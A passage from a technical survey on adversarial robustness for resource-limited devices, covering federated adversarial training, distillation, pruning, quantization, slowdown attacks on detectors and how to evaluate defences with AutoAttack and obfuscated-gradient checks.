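| All: whole network, adversarially | 64.7% | 33.3% |
| 20%: whole network, adversarially; 80%: whole network, standard training | 74.8% | 19.2% |
| 20%: whole network; 80%: one of two modules, all adversarially | 65.4% | 32.2% |
| 20%: whole network; 80%: one of four modules, all adversarially | 63.2% | 29.3% |

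Robustness fell sharply when most devices used standard training. With modules, it stayed close to the top row of the table, though there was a drop of about four points with four modules.

The resource savings are less certain because FADE's figures are counts rather than measurements on devices. Using four modules cut memory by more than 70%, but this figure includes only the weights that the device loads. Activations take up most of the memory in the early layers of such a network, so the real saving could be smaller. The number of operations fell by 50% to 75%, depending on the number of modules.

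A smaller network would be simpler, but it loses a lot of clean accuracy. In the FedProphet study, Tang and colleagues compared a small network with one that needs five times the memory, using federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Relative memory | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, three convolutional layers | 1 | 66.57% | 54.33% |
| VGG16 | 5 | 79.74% | 56.76% |
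| VGG16, each device training a slimmed-down copy | 1 | 67.14% | 54.13% |

The larger network beat the small one by 13 points on clean accuracy but by only 2.4 points on robust accuracy, so the small network may be good enough for a detector under constant attack. The slimmed-down copies, made by leaving out part of every layer, were no better than the small network.

### Why separately trained modules can lose robustness

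A module can resist attacks as measured at its own output layer and still pass a harmful change on to the next module. Suppose a module produces two features, z₁ and z₂, and its extra output layer uses only z₁. If an attacker changes z₂ from 1 to −10, the module's own loss stays the same, so adversarial training on that loss does not train the module to prevent the change. If the next module relies on z₂, the whole network can fail.

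FedProphet addresses this by adding a penalty of (μ/2)‖z‖² to each module's loss, where z is the list of the module's output features, so large features raise the loss even if the output layer does not use them. If an attack can raise the loss by at most c, and the loss has zero gradient at the clean features, it can move those features by at most √(2c/μ).

With c = 0.02, this limit is 0.2 for μ = 1, which would be a useful guarantee. The main experiments used μ = 0.00001, which gives a limit of 63. Larger penalties interfered with training, which could fail altogether at μ = 0.0001 and above. The extra output layer also limits how far the features move on most inputs, but the experiments are stronger evidence for FedProphet than this bound.

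The server splits the network into the fewest modules that fit the weakest device, then has the devices train them in order. Once the first module is trained, its weights stay fixed and its outputs become the inputs of the second. Each later module receives features instead of the image, so it trains against changes to those features. To set the limit on these changes, the server starts from how far an attack moved the previous module's outputs. It then raises the limit if clean accuracy has become too high relative to robust accuracy, and lowers it if clean accuracy has become too low.

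Devices with spare memory train several modules together, as long as this takes no longer than the slowest device needs to train one. The table shows how much this contributes when the server picks strong and weak devices equally often.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network, with swapping | 79.74% | 56.76% | 46.56% | 19.76% |
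| FedProphet | 77.79% | 59.22% | 45.04% | 19.74% |
| FedProphet, one module per device | 71.66% | 57.18% | 14.67% | 7.93% |

FedProphet nearly matches training the whole network, but on Caltech-256, a dataset of larger photographs in 256 classes, it needs the stronger devices. With a larger share of weak devices, its robust accuracy on Caltech-256 fell to 14.93%. The bottom row is the best guide to how a fleet made up only of weak devices would perform.

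In FedRBN, an earlier method, weak devices do standard training and receive batch-normalization statistics copied from devices that train adversarially. In the same comparison, FedRBN reached 42.88% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 but only 3.14% on Caltech-256.

### Simulated savings

FedProphet reduces training memory by about 80%, from 302 MB to 60 MB for VGG16 and from 1,130 MB to 224 MB for the ResNet-34 used on Caltech-256. These figures come from a formula that adds up weights, gradients, momentum and activations. The out-of-memory failures that Prashanthi S.K and colleagues encountered suggest that a real board would need more memory than this.

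In simulations, the total training time was 1.9 to 10.8 times shorter than for training the whole network with swapping. Tang and colleagues took each device's speed, memory and storage bandwidth from a list of specifications, and assumed that other programs left between 0 and 20% of the memory free. Much of the speed-up comes from avoiding swapping, so a device with enough memory for the whole network would gain much less.

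The listed devices are also powerful by IoT standards. They include phone chips, a Jetson TX2 and laptop graphics cards, and the smallest has 1 GB of memory. Even so, the simulated CIFAR-10 run took about 26 hours.

### Microcontrollers

Mohammed Rajhi and Niki Pissinou have proposed two methods for devices with few resources. *Adversarial Training Method for Machine Learning Model in a Resource-Constrained Environment* (2023) combines adversarial training with elastic weight consolidation, a technique that holds important weights near their earlier values. In its standard form, the penalty is

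(λ/2) × the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² over all weights

Here θᵢ* is the earlier value of weight i, and Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predictions depend on that weight. The proposal is meant to prevent overfitting to adversarial examples and reduce computation without losing accuracy.

The penalty does not make an attack step faster, so any reduction in computation has to come from needing fewer steps or epochs. It also requires storing two numbers for every weight, θᵢ* and Fᵢ, which is a drawback when memory is limited. The abstract claims lower computation but gives no times, energy figures or hardware details.

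Rajhi and Pissinou (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Limited-Resource Devices Through Asymmetric Disturbances*, aim to save computation with asymmetric perturbations. Measuring how much both methods save would require timing them on a named device against single-step training at the same robust accuracy.

None of the studies above measured the time, energy or peak memory that adversarial training needs on a microcontroller, or the robust accuracy of a model trained there. The work from 2025 and 2026 does not fill this gap either, since *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* and *Recti-Q* are about adapting to new conditions, not resisting attacks.

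A rough calculation suggests that adversarial training on the device might be feasible for very small models. The smallest neural detector that Hakim and colleagues built needs 400 multiplications per decision. PGD-10 training takes as much work as 23 forward passes, or 9,200 multiplications per example, so twenty epochs on 10,000 records would take 1.84 billion multiplications. If a 64 MHz chip needs ten clock cycles per multiplication, including overheads, training would take about five minutes and, at 30 mW, use about 9 J.

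The weights and gradients would take up only 3.4 KB, but the 10,000 records would need 640 KB at four bytes per feature, which is more memory than many microcontrollers have. Storing the data could therefore be harder than training a model this small.

Low-precision arithmetic could also weaken the attack. Many microcontrollers run models in 8-bit integers, where a small gradient can round to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a PGD step would leave that feature unchanged, and the model would train on perturbations weaker than the budget allows. A developer could check for this by computing the same attacks in 32-bit arithmetic on a server and comparing the losses.

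## Training on a server and deploying a small robust model

A server can do all the adversarial training for a device that doesn't have to learn from its own data. The device still has to store and run the finished network, and a robust network usually needs to be larger than an ordinary one.

### Why robustness takes a larger network

Suppose two inputs of class +1 lie at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and one input of class −1 lies at (1, 0.5). A linear classifier can get all three right with the line x₂ = 0.25, but no straight line can separate the classes with a margin above 0.25. Any separating line that is at least some distance from both +1 inputs is also at least that far from their midpoint, (1, 0), which is only 0.5 from the −1 input.

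The boundary therefore has to bend to withstand an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The rule "class +1 if |x₁ − 1| is above 0.5" gives every input a margin of 0.5, but a network needs two hidden units to compute the absolute value and none to compute the straight line. This may be why the smallest MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained failed, since they had enough capacity to separate the digits but not the ℓ∞ boxes around them.

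The extra capacity uses memory, time and energy for every decision. A smaller network may lose mostly clean accuracy, as in the FedProphet experiments. An operator can limit the loss by training a large network on the server and then shrinking it. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the large one, pruning removes weights, and quantization stores the weights at lower precision.

### Distillation from a robust teacher

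Distillation trains a small "student" network on the class probabilities of a larger "teacher". A teacher's output of 70% cat and 25% dog contains more information than the label "cat" alone. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, combined this with adversarial training. Their method, ARD, minimises

α · t² · KL(S(x + δ), T(x)) + (1 − α) · L(S(x), y)

S and T are the probabilities from the student and the teacher, and KL is the same measure of difference as in TRADES. Both networks' scores are first divided by the temperature t, which evens out the probabilities when t is above 1. The default setting, α = 1, removes the second term. Training works as follows:

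1. Train the teacher adversarially and freeze its weights.
2. Attack the student with PGD to find the δ that most raises its loss on the true label.
3. Run the teacher on the clean input.
4. Update the student so that its prediction on the attacked input matches the teacher's prediction on the clean one.

The attack runs only on the student, but a large teacher still adds a lot of computation. The WideResNet teacher needs 70 times as many operations per input as the MobileNetV2 student. By the earlier count, PGD-10 training takes as much computation as 23 student passes, so a single teacher pass would account for three quarters of the total. The server can compute the teacher's outputs once and store them if training doesn't crop or flip the images differently each epoch.

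Goldblum and colleagues first tried distillation without any attack on the student. These are their CIFAR-10 results for MobileNetV2 students that trained on clean images only:

| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, PGD-20 | Student, clean | Student, PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 76.5% | 44.5% | 76.9% | 38.2% |
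| WideResNet-34-10, PGD training | 84.4% | 45.8% | 92.5% | 5.5% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | 85.6% | 21.7% |

The student retained most of the robustness of the PGD-trained ResNet-18 but gained very little from the two larger teachers. Distillation on clean images constrains the student's predictions only on those images, so a student can match its teacher there while relying on brittle features. The 92.5% student probably did this, since its clean accuracy was well above its teacher's.

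With ARD, the student distilled from a ResNet-18 reached 50.2% accuracy under PGD-20, 12 points more than without the attack and more than its teacher. But that teacher was weak compared with the ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues tuned, which reached 48.5% under AutoAttack, a harder test. The result is good evidence that attacking the student during distillation helps, but not that students can be expected to beat well-trained teachers.

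*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that some robust teachers make students less robust than training without a teacher. It compares teachers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, by using six distillation methods to train ResNet-18 students. TRADES without a teacher gives 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the study classes a teacher as ineffective if its students average more than three points below that.

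A teacher's own robust accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing it. It is safer to run a short trial with each candidate teacher and compare the resulting students' AutoAttack accuracy, with a network of the student's size trained with TRADES as the control.

### Pruning by robust loss

Pruning usually starts from a trained network, sets the least useful weights to zero, and trains the rest further. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. The linear classifier from the earlier sections shows how this can go wrong. With weights (1, 5) and input (0.5, 0.1), each feature adds 0.5 to the score. Removing the smaller weight leaves (0, 5), and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can lower the score from 0.5 to −0.5. If the larger weight is removed instead, leaving (1, 0), the same attacker can lower the score only to 0.3.

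The two choices look equally good on clean data, so only the loss under attack can distinguish them. Adversarial training would already have reduced the fragile weight, which helps explain why pruning by size works fairly well on robust networks.

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, choose the weights by their effect on the robust loss:

1. Train the full network adversarially, then freeze its weights.
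2. Give every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself.
3. For each batch, run the network using only the weights with the largest scores, such as the top 10%. Compute the adversarial loss and update all the scores, so that a weight outside the selection can return.
4. Fix the final selection and train the remaining weights adversarially.

The table gives their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack second. The full network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% accuracy under attack.

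| Weights removed | HYDRA | Smallest weights removed | Sparse network trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

Training a large network and then pruning it clearly beats training a sparse network directly. HYDRA outperforms removing the smallest weights modestly at 90% pruning and by a large margin at 99%. Its results depend heavily on the initial scores, and random scores gave only about 45% robust accuracy at 90% pruning.

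Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, compared seven robust pruning methods under AutoAttack, with 80% of the weights removed. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training, no pruning | 87.1% | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| HYDRA | 77.4% | 43.7% | 1.77 |
| HARP, which also learns how much to remove from each layer | 83.8% | 45.4% | 1.81 |
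| RST, which selects weights from an untrained network | 61.0% | 18.4% | 1.86 |
| EED, a pruned ensemble | 86.1% | 48.1% | 1.86 |

EED, Jung and Song's own method, prunes one network in several different ways, keeping about 5% of the weights each time, and averages the predictions of the small networks. Four of them together are as large as one network with 80% of its weights removed. EED matches the unpruned network here, though an independent test would make the result more convincing. The ranking of the other methods isn't stable, since HYDRA beat HARP under AutoAttack on VGG-16.

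Removing 80% of the weights made the network less than twice as fast on a workstation GPU, because the zeros are scattered and ordinary hardware can't skip them all efficiently. Storage also shrinks less than the weight count suggests. The pruned ResNet-18 has 2.2 million weights, which take 2.2 MB at eight bits each, and marking their positions with one bit per original weight adds 1.4 MB. The total of 3.6 MB is still too much for most microcontrollers, which need a smaller architecture from the start.

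### Why a compressible layer can amplify an attack

Removing whole neurons or filters reduces memory use and computation more reliably than setting scattered individual weights to zero, but it may also harm robustness more. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) traces this risk to how much a layer can amplify a small change in its input.

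Suppose a layer scales each of four independent directions by 1. Its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) is √4 = 2. Another layer with the same norm could scale one direction by 2 and the others by 0. That layer is easy to compress, because removing the three zeroed directions loses nothing, but it doubles any change along the remaining one. Three such layers in a row could multiply a change by eight, although their strongest directions rarely line up that well.

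Their theorem generalises this. If k of a layer's h stretching factors (its singular values) dominate the rest, the largest factor is at most

[(1 − e) / (1 − b)] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

Here ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, e is the share of the total that lies outside the top k, and b measures how unequal the top k are. A smaller k raises the limit. The limit can be loose. In the example, the formula gives exactly 1 for the first layer but 4 for the second, which is twice the second layer's true value.

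A similar result covers ℓ∞ attacks on layers in which a few neurons have most of the weight. Zeros within a neuron's own weights have the opposite effect. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can become 0.2 in a neuron with four weights of 0.5, but only 0.1 in a neuron with a single weight of 1, which has the same sum of squares. The theory is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a few neurons or directions than against scattered pruning like HYDRA's.

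An upper limit can't show that a particular network is fragile, but in experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, robust accuracy fell as compressibility rose, including under adversarial training. They used training penalties and low-rank layers to make fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks more compressible. When they pruned two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the more compressible one kept more of its accuracy at high pruning ratios but never matched the other's unpruned accuracy.

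Removing a similar share of the total weight from each layer, instead of the same number of filters, reduced the damage. So did keeping the largest filters closer to one another in size during training. Barsbey and colleagues recommend combining moderate pruning with quantization or distillation. They also cite benchmarks in which specialised robust pruning methods only slightly outperformed pruning by size.

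### When to quantize

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart, and rounding changes a weight by at most half of that, 0.0039. The 8-bit weights need a quarter of the storage of 32-bit weights.

Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a trained network, using some training data to set the range of each layer's outputs. Quantization-aware training continues training with the rounding simulated in the forward pass. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass is computed as if rounding left every number unchanged.

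In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) include compression in robust training from the start. For every batch, their method, CACTUS, computes the loss of the full network and of one or more compressed versions, then updates the shared weights to lower the average. For quantization, it replaces rounding with the worst change to the weights within a set limit, such as half a rounding step.

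This is much more pessimistic than real rounding. For a neuron with 100 inputs, all equal to 1, the worst combination of rounding errors shifts the output by 0.39, while random errors typically shift it by about 0.02 because they mostly cancel. Training against the worst case could therefore reduce accuracy to prevent errors that real rounding almost never causes. Xu and Singh nevertheless report better clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods in most of their tests. Certified accuracy counts only inputs with a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction, so these results may not carry over to PGD training.

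The simpler approach is to finish adversarial training at full precision, quantize the network, and measure clean and robust accuracy again. If robust accuracy has fallen by more than the sampling error, the server can continue adversarial training with the rounding simulated. Robust accuracy should be measured throughout this extra training, because Barsbey and colleagues found that fine-tuning after pruning can itself create vulnerability, with robust accuracy falling much faster than clean accuracy.

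### Does 8-bit arithmetic protect a model?

Some experiments suggest that quantization makes a network more robust without adversarial training. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) compare their attack with results that Costa and Pinto published in 2024 for the same small CIFAR-10 network. All versions of the network were 84% to 89% accurate before any attack.

| Attack | Model outputs the attacker uses | 32-bit accuracy | 8-bit accuracy |
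| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZOO | Class scores | 24.7% | 87.5% |
| Square, ℓ∞ | Class scores | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Square, ℓ2 | Class scores | 47.3% | 67.8% |
| Boundary | Labels only | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| GeoDA | Labels only | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| PGD on a copy of the model (Huckelberry and colleagues) | Labels only | 40.2% | 38.0% |

The 8-bit network resists only the attacks that use class scores. ZOO, for example, estimates the gradient by altering the input slightly and measuring the change in the scores. Rounding can erase that change, which leaves ZOO without a usable gradient estimate. Attacks that use only labels reduce both versions of the network to similar accuracy.

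The Boundary attack needed larger changes on the 8-bit network, with an ℓ∞ size of 0.08 compared with 0.01. The 8-bit network may have wider margins, or the attack may have been worse at finding small changes.

Huckelberry and colleagues avoided the rounding problem by attacking a full-precision copy of the 8-bit model. They sent 50,000 images to the original, recorded its labels, and trained the copy to reproduce them. The copy gave the same label as the original on about 83% of images. They then ran PGD on the copy with ε = 8/255 and sent the altered images to the original. On three microcontroller boards, collecting the labels would take 0.5 to 3.4 hours. The attacker needs suitable images and temporary access to the device's input.

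Their attack lowered accuracy by 47.3 points on the 8-bit network and 44.6 points on the 32-bit one. This small difference doesn't support their conclusion that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized models. A better explanation is that both versions have much the same weakness and that rounding hides it from some attacks. On a person-detection task, the attack lowered accuracy by only 10 to 13 points, again with little difference between the versions.

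*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) reports a similar result for white-box attacks on two small networks that classify brain signals by which of four movements a person is imagining. PGD ran on a simulated 8-bit version of the networks with usable gradients.

| Network | Version | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEGNet | 32-bit | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| EEGNet | Half the weights removed | 58.4% | 23.6% |
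| EEGNet | 8-bit, post-training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 57.5% | 22.5% |
| EEGNet | 70% of weights removed | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| ShallowConvNet | 32-bit | 57.7% | 42.4% |
| ShallowConvNet | Half the weights removed | 57.5% | 42.1% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, post-training | 57.6% | 42.1% |

Guessing among four classes gives 25% accuracy. EEGNet is already close to that under attack, so its versions have little room to differ, and this is the only reason the version with 70% of its weights removed loses hardly any accuracy. The ShallowConvNet results are more informative because they are well above 25% and still almost identical.

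Attacks computed on the 32-bit EEGNet were more than 99% as effective against the 8-bit version as attacks computed directly on it. An attacker who obtains the full-precision model from the server can therefore use it to attack the devices. Both studies show that compression alone is not a defence, but neither used adversarial training, so they don't measure how much robustness an adversarially trained model loses when it is compressed.

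### Faults in the stored weights

Memory faults can also change a deployed network. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, simulated faults that fix weights at zero in a small MNIST network pruned by up to 80%. Such a fault has the same effect as pruning a random weight without retraining.

Adversarially trained networks began to lose clean accuracy at lower fault rates than networks with standard training, and the difference became clear above 20% faults. Without faults, even the network with 80% of its weights pruned kept 98.3% clean accuracy and 89.6% accuracy under PGD attack. Pruning had no consistent effect on fault tolerance. At 40% faults, clean accuracy averaged 70% for the unpruned networks, 94% with 40% pruning and 72% with 80% pruning.

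These averages are unreliable, because the unpruned result had a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs. The fault rates are also very high, and the simulation doesn't reproduce a particular chip's behaviour. Still, the study is a reason to test robust models that will run on unreliable memory against many random fault patterns, at the rates the manufacturer expects.

### Attacks that slow the device

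Some attacks aim to make a model too slow instead of wrong. An object detector proposes many candidate boxes for each image, then compares overlapping boxes and removes duplicates. An attacker can alter the image so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes around objects that don't exist. If there are n boxes, the comparisons take time proportional to n² and the data transfers take time proportional to n. To process a frame within a time T, the device needs

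a·n² + b·n < T − T_net

where T_net is the time the network itself takes, and a and b depend on the hardware. Solving for n gives the largest number of boxes the device can handle:

n < [−b + √(b² + 4a(T − T_net))] / (2a)

If a = 0.00002 ms, b = 0.001 ms, and 20 ms remain after the network has run, the limit is about 975 boxes. Twice as many would take 78 ms. A fixed cap on the number of boxes would prevent such an overrun but could also discard real objects in a crowded scene.

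*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) defends object detectors with adversarial training. The attack used in training raises the loss on "objectness", the detector's confidence that a region contains an object. A mask confines the attack's changes to the background, where false objects appear most easily. Training alternates with updates to the mask until the number of boxes the detector produces under attack is within the device's limit.

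On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, cutting the time per frame from about 77 to 23 ms. The table gives detection accuracy for YOLOv5s, one of the detectors, as mAP50, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds the right objects in roughly the right places. Overload is one of the three slowing attacks that Wang and colleagues tested.

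| Training | Everyday photographs, clean | Everyday photographs, Overload | Driving scenes, clean | Driving scenes, Overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 73.3 | 4.5 | 50.7 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial, background only | 68.9 | 53.3 | 34.6 | 26.5 |

The loss of clean accuracy is small on everyday photographs (the PASCAL-VOC dataset) but 16 points on driving scenes, which is a large loss for use in a vehicle. The perturbation budget in training was only 1/255. An attacker who knows about the defence could also design a stronger attack than the three existing ones.

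The same risk applies to other models whose running time depends on the input. EED, for example, saves time by running fewer of its small networks when their predictions already agree. An attacker could alter an input so that the predictions don't agree and the device has to run every network.

### From the server to the device

Putting these methods together, a developer can work in this order:

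1. **Set the limits.** Write down the memory, energy and time per decision that the device allows, along with the threat model. Include the worst running time if it depends on the input.
2. **Train.** Train a large robust network on the server, and a small one with TRADES as a control. If the small one is good enough, use it and go straight to quantization.
3. **Shrink.** Use distillation if the device needs a different architecture. Otherwise prune in stages, removing whole filters if the hardware can't take advantage of scattered zeros. Quantize last, and measure clean and robust accuracy after each change.
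4. **Retrain.** Continue adversarial training with the pruning fixed and the rounding simulated. Keep the checkpoint whose compressed version has the best robust accuracy on validation data.
5. **Test the version that will run.** Attack the simulated 8-bit model directly, and also transfer attacks to it from the full-precision one. Then run the same clean and altered inputs on the device and compare the predictions. Rehman and Shafique found 95% to 98% agreement on a Jetson Orin Nano.
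6. **Time it on the device.** On the same board, 8-bit arithmetic cut ShallowConvNet's time per decision by 26% but roughly doubled EEGNet's, probably because part of EEGNet still ran in 32-bit arithmetic and the board had to keep converting between formats.

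## How to test what was gained and lost

A better attack might succeed on an input where another failed, so accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A weak attack gives a limit far too high to be useful. The loss of clean accuracy is easier to measure, but this requires a comparison with a similar model given standard training, which many papers omit.

### How gradients can mislead an attack

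A model can withstand FGSM and PGD even though its decision boundary has not moved. The logistic classifier from the earlier sections, with weights (1, 5), gives the input (0.5, 0.1) a score of 1.0 and a margin of 0.167. Multiplying both weights by 20 raises the score to 20 but does not change the boundary or the margin. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the right class now rounds to exactly 1. The input gradient contains the factor 1 − σ(s), so it becomes zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. A test at ε = 0.2 would count this input as robust, although subtracting 0.2 from each feature still causes a misclassification.

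Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They describe three causes and a way around each:

- Shattered gradients come from operations such as rounding, whose gradient is zero or doesn't exist. The attacker runs the operation normally in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
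- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the input or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that feed a network's output back into it many times. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid differentiating through the loop.

BPDA is simple enough to try by hand. Suppose a defence rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the logistic classifier, which keeps its original weights. The gradient through the rounding is zero, so FGSM fails. If the attacker instead computes the gradient as if rounding left every number unchanged, FGSM finds (0.3, −0.1) as before. Rounding doesn't change that input, so the classifier still scores it −0.2 and misclassifies it.

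Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to reduce four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and three to 5%, 9% and 55%. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and they found no sign that its gradients were misleading.

### Five warning signs

The same study lists five results that suggest a gradient problem. All of them are cheap to check:

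1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one. The multi-step search has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has more information.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image with one from another class, so accuracy should reach 0%.
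4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points per input.
5. A much larger budget barely increases the attack's success.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* gives an idea of the normal decline in the last check. For PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% that a network would get by giving every image the same label. A model that keeps most of its accuracy at 32/255 should be tested with a better attack before the result is trusted.

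Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence's gradients are reliable. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs do not cover every case of misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list might be incomplete.

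A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is a warning sign, but it can also occur with a model that really is robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST network with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. Their best white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88%, and a black-box attack reduced it about a point further, to 93.97%. The proof rules out a large hidden weakness. The warning sign therefore shows that the white-box attack needs improvement, but not how much a better attack would lower the measured accuracy.

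### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. Its settings are the same for every model:

1. APGD-CE runs AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole budget, and takes 100 steps. At steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals, it checks its progress. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and continues from the best point so far.
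2. APGD-T runs the same search on a different loss and aims at one wrong class at a time, for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB-T is a version of FAB, the boundary search described earlier, and also aims at nine target classes.
4. Square is a black-box attack that uses only class scores. It changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

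An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The loss in APGD-T solves the scaling problem from the logistic example. In its basic form, for an image that the network still classifies correctly, it is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest class scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by ten changes neither this value nor the direction of its gradient, whereas cross-entropy would be left with almost no gradient. The version that aims at a particular class has a slightly different denominator.

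Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The table shows six of the models. The first, second and last come from PGD training and TRADES. Feature scattering and neural level sets are training methods from 2019, and k-winners-take-all is a network that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero.

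| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% | 60.6% |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
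| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

For PGD training and TRADES on CIFAR-10, the three white-box attacks (APGD-CE, APGD-T and FAB-T) agree to within about two points and Square is clearly weaker, which is the normal pattern. APGD-CE hardly affects the neural level sets model because almost all of the model's gradients are zero. On k-winners-take-all, FAB-T finds no adversarial examples, while Square beats every white-box attack. Across all 49 models, APGD-T fell short of the best attack by up to 12 points, FAB-T by up to 59, Square by up to 70 and APGD-CE by up to 89, so a tester who ran only one of them could have been wrong by a wide margin.

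*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automates these comparisons, screening models before the main test with a threshold of 0.15 (15 points) for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. On k-winners-take-all, Square beats APGD-CE by 20 points but APGD-T by only 12, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which white-box attack is used.

The full test is slow. If each attack step counts as two forward passes, as before, an image that survives all four attacks takes about 8,800 forward passes. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, those images take 44 million forward passes, as much computation as 38 epochs of PGD-10 training.

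Researchers therefore often use fewer images or fewer attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used 1,024 images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test set and left out FAB, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point above the published ones. These shortcuts are fine for comparing models on the same images, unless the sample is very small. One model with 59.5% accuracy on the full test set scores 52% in a 50-image demonstration that runs only the two APGD attacks.

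### Adapting the attack to the defence

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and some defences need further testing. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use AutoAttack to rank the defences in their *RobustBench* collection. They accept a defence only if its gradients are generally non-zero, its output is not random, and it does not run an optimisation loop on each input. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

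AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of some models that RobustBench accepts. RobustBench therefore also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, including attacks written for that defence. The next table compares this figure with the AutoAttack result for four defences that modify an already robust network. MeanSparse blocks small variations in a network's features, as described in the section on computation. The neural ODE defence adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

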